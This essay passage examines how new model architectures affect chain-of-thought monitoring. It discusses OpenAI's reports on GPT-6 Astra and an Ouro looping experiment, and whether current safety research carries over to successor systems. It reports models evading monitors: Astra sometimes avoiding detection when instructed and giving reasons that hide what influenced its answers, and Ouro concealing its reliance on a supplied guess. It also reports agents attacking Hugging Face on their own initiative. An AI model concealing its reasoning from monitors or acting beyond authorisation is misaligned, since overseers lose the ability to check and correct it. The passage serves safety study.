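- If it writes 1,000 tokens, a line of reasoning can pass through about 48,000 layers, with a written token after every 48.
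- The larger Ouro model goes through its 48 layers four times, so it can take 192 steps between tokens.
- A model that fed its internal numbers back to the bottom without turning them into words could reason for as long as it liked and leave nothing to read.

Korbak and colleagues warned that models of this last kind might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. They also warned that even with ordinary transformers, some harmful acts take little reasoning, and heavy reinforcement learning could make the text drift from readable English. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when choosing an architecture.

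OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra fourteen months later and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. It used tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. In these tests, a second model, the monitor, receives Astra's reasoning, its actions or both, and answers a question about what Astra did. In one type of test, the researchers add a hint to a problem and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced Astra's answer.

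OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning, which is sometimes almost absent and often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared texts of equal length, the gap mostly closed for longer ones. It remained in two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that include a patient's opinion. In those tests, the added information influenced Astra's answers, but Astra gave reasons that looked independent of it. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

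OpenAI also instructed Astra to avoid detection, and Astra sometimes succeeded. The company found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and in its other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI still concluded that developers need ways to check a model without relying on its chain of thought.

Sources disagree about whether the architecture caused the decline. Two days before the release, The Information reported that Astra uses looping. Kahn treats this as established, Raschka considers it likely but unconfirmed, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) notes that OpenAI disputes a report that a new technique made the model's thoughts less transparent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.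 If he is right, Astra can take at most twice as many steps between tokens as GPT-4 could, which is far short of reasoning without text. Pachocki agrees that monitoring is getting harder, but for reasons that do not depend on architecture. Raschka suggests that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and needs to write out less of its reasoning.

Wang and colleagues directly tested the effect of looping. They gave Ouro models questions along with the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, and had a monitor check the model's reasoning for an acknowledgment that it relied on the guess. Their score allows for questions the model could have answered anyway. If a model gets 40 percent right without the guess and 80 percent with it, at least half of its successes with the guess must come from it. If the monitor finds that acknowledgment in 30 percent of those successes, the score is 0.3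 / 0.5, or 60 percent.

When the researchers told the smaller Ouro model to conceal its use of the guess, its scores fell on three tasks as they increased the number of loops:

| Task | Score with 4 loops | Score with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks were fairly stable, and looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. The logic task had only 50 questions. Eight loops is twice as many as Ouro's developers trained it to use, so a malfunction could have lowered the scores, but this seems unlikely because the model solved most of the tasks about as well as before. Looping can apparently make small models harder to monitor when they are trying to hide something, but we can't tell from this experiment what happened in Astra, which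 is far larger and may not loop at all.

Other candidates would affect monitoring differently. A linear-attention hybrid should still need to write out its reasoning, because its running summary passes from one token to the next within the same layer and never from the top layer to the bottom. Most diffusion models start each pass from the text the previous pass produced, so a monitor could read the successive drafts. A JEPA plans in lists of numbers, so a monitor would have no text to read.

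Researchers are working on ways to translate internal reasoning into text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes a decoder that learns alongside the model and turns each internal state into a written step. It also cites a study in which a classifier detected bad reasoning from a model's internal states even when the output looked fine. Such tools could recover some of the monitoring ability that would be lost. But they have to be built and checked for each new design, whereas an English chain of thought needs no decoder.

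Critics of Astra worry mainly about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and another of Korbak's co-authors, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wants companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how much reasoning their architectures allow without text. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), such a safety case works only if advanced AIs "keep looking like LLMs", though if they don't, a second model that translates their reasoning might be enough.

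### Will present safety research still be useful?

The case for working on present systems rests partly on the idea that a successor may resemble them. Astral Codex Ten argues that artificial general intelligence will very likely use neural networks, since the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. If a successor uses both, researchers can adapt many of their methods for inspecting and training networks. Defenders of this work add that a capable and trustworthy language model could help test and supervise a successor. Security measures and monitoring of a system's actions also depend little on its architecture.

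*New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* summarises Steven Byrnes's view that a brain-like system would have an explicit reward function, a rule that scores what happens to it, and that designing this rule well is an unsolved problem. The system would also keep learning after release, so a test of its behaviour in January might be out of date by June. Current methods for adjusting a model already trained on human text would offer limited help with either problem.

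*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that a dangerous AI would be able to plot carefully and in secret, and that language models do not think this way. It therefore treats their good behaviour as a sign that they are not on a path to general intelligence, and as little reason to expect that a general intelligence would behave well.

A defender of present research can reply that this argument is hard to test, because any well-behaved system can be dismissed as not the real thing. Recent events also count against it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative. Kahn reports that investigators pieced together what had happened largely by reading the models' chains of thought. Present systems can evidently produce some of the behaviour that safety researchers worry about. Byrnes could accept this and still object that it does not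 help anyone write a reward function. "Neural network" is also a very broad category, and two neural networks can differ in everything that matters for safety.

The disagreement is partly about the chance, *p*, that a very different system takes over, and partly about the share, *s*, of present work that would still apply to it. As a rough estimate, the expected share that stays useful is 1 − *p*(1 − *s*). If *p* is 50 percent and *s* is 20 percent, the expected share is 60 percent. Someone as confident as Byrnes might put *p* at 95 percent, which lowers it to 24 percent with the same *s*. Even then, present research protects people from the systems they are using now. The low figure is a better argument for putting more people on brain-like systems, which few researchers study, than for abandoning language models.

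The value of *s* depends largely on whether the successor first learns from human text. The last two columns of the table are judgements based on the evidence above, and the final column is especially uncertain because nobody has built a general system of that kind.

| Level | What it depends on | Carry-over to hybrids, looped models and diffusion models (judgement) | Carry-over to a JEPA or brain-like system (judgement) |
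|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | A similar internal structure | High for hybrids, moderate for the others | Very low |
| Training methods and scaling laws | Gradient descent and a measurable loss | High for methods, low for fitted constants | High for a JEPA, unknown for a brain-like system |
| Data and tests | Text as input and output | High | Low for data, moderate for tests of practical tasks |
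| Serving software and chips | Large multiplications and a known memory pattern | High for chips, moderate for software | Moderate for a JEPA, unknown for a brain-like system |
| Interpretability | Access to internal numbers and an output stage that turns them into words | Moderate: tools need adapting | Low for tools, moderate for research strategy |
| Training for desired behaviour | Earlier learning from human text | High, with new safety tests | Low |
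| Monitoring of written reasoning | The need and the habit of reasoning in text | High for hybrids, moderate for diffusion, uncertain for looped models | Very low |
| Legal thresholds based on computing | A stable relation between operations and ability | Moderate: numbers need adjusting | Low |
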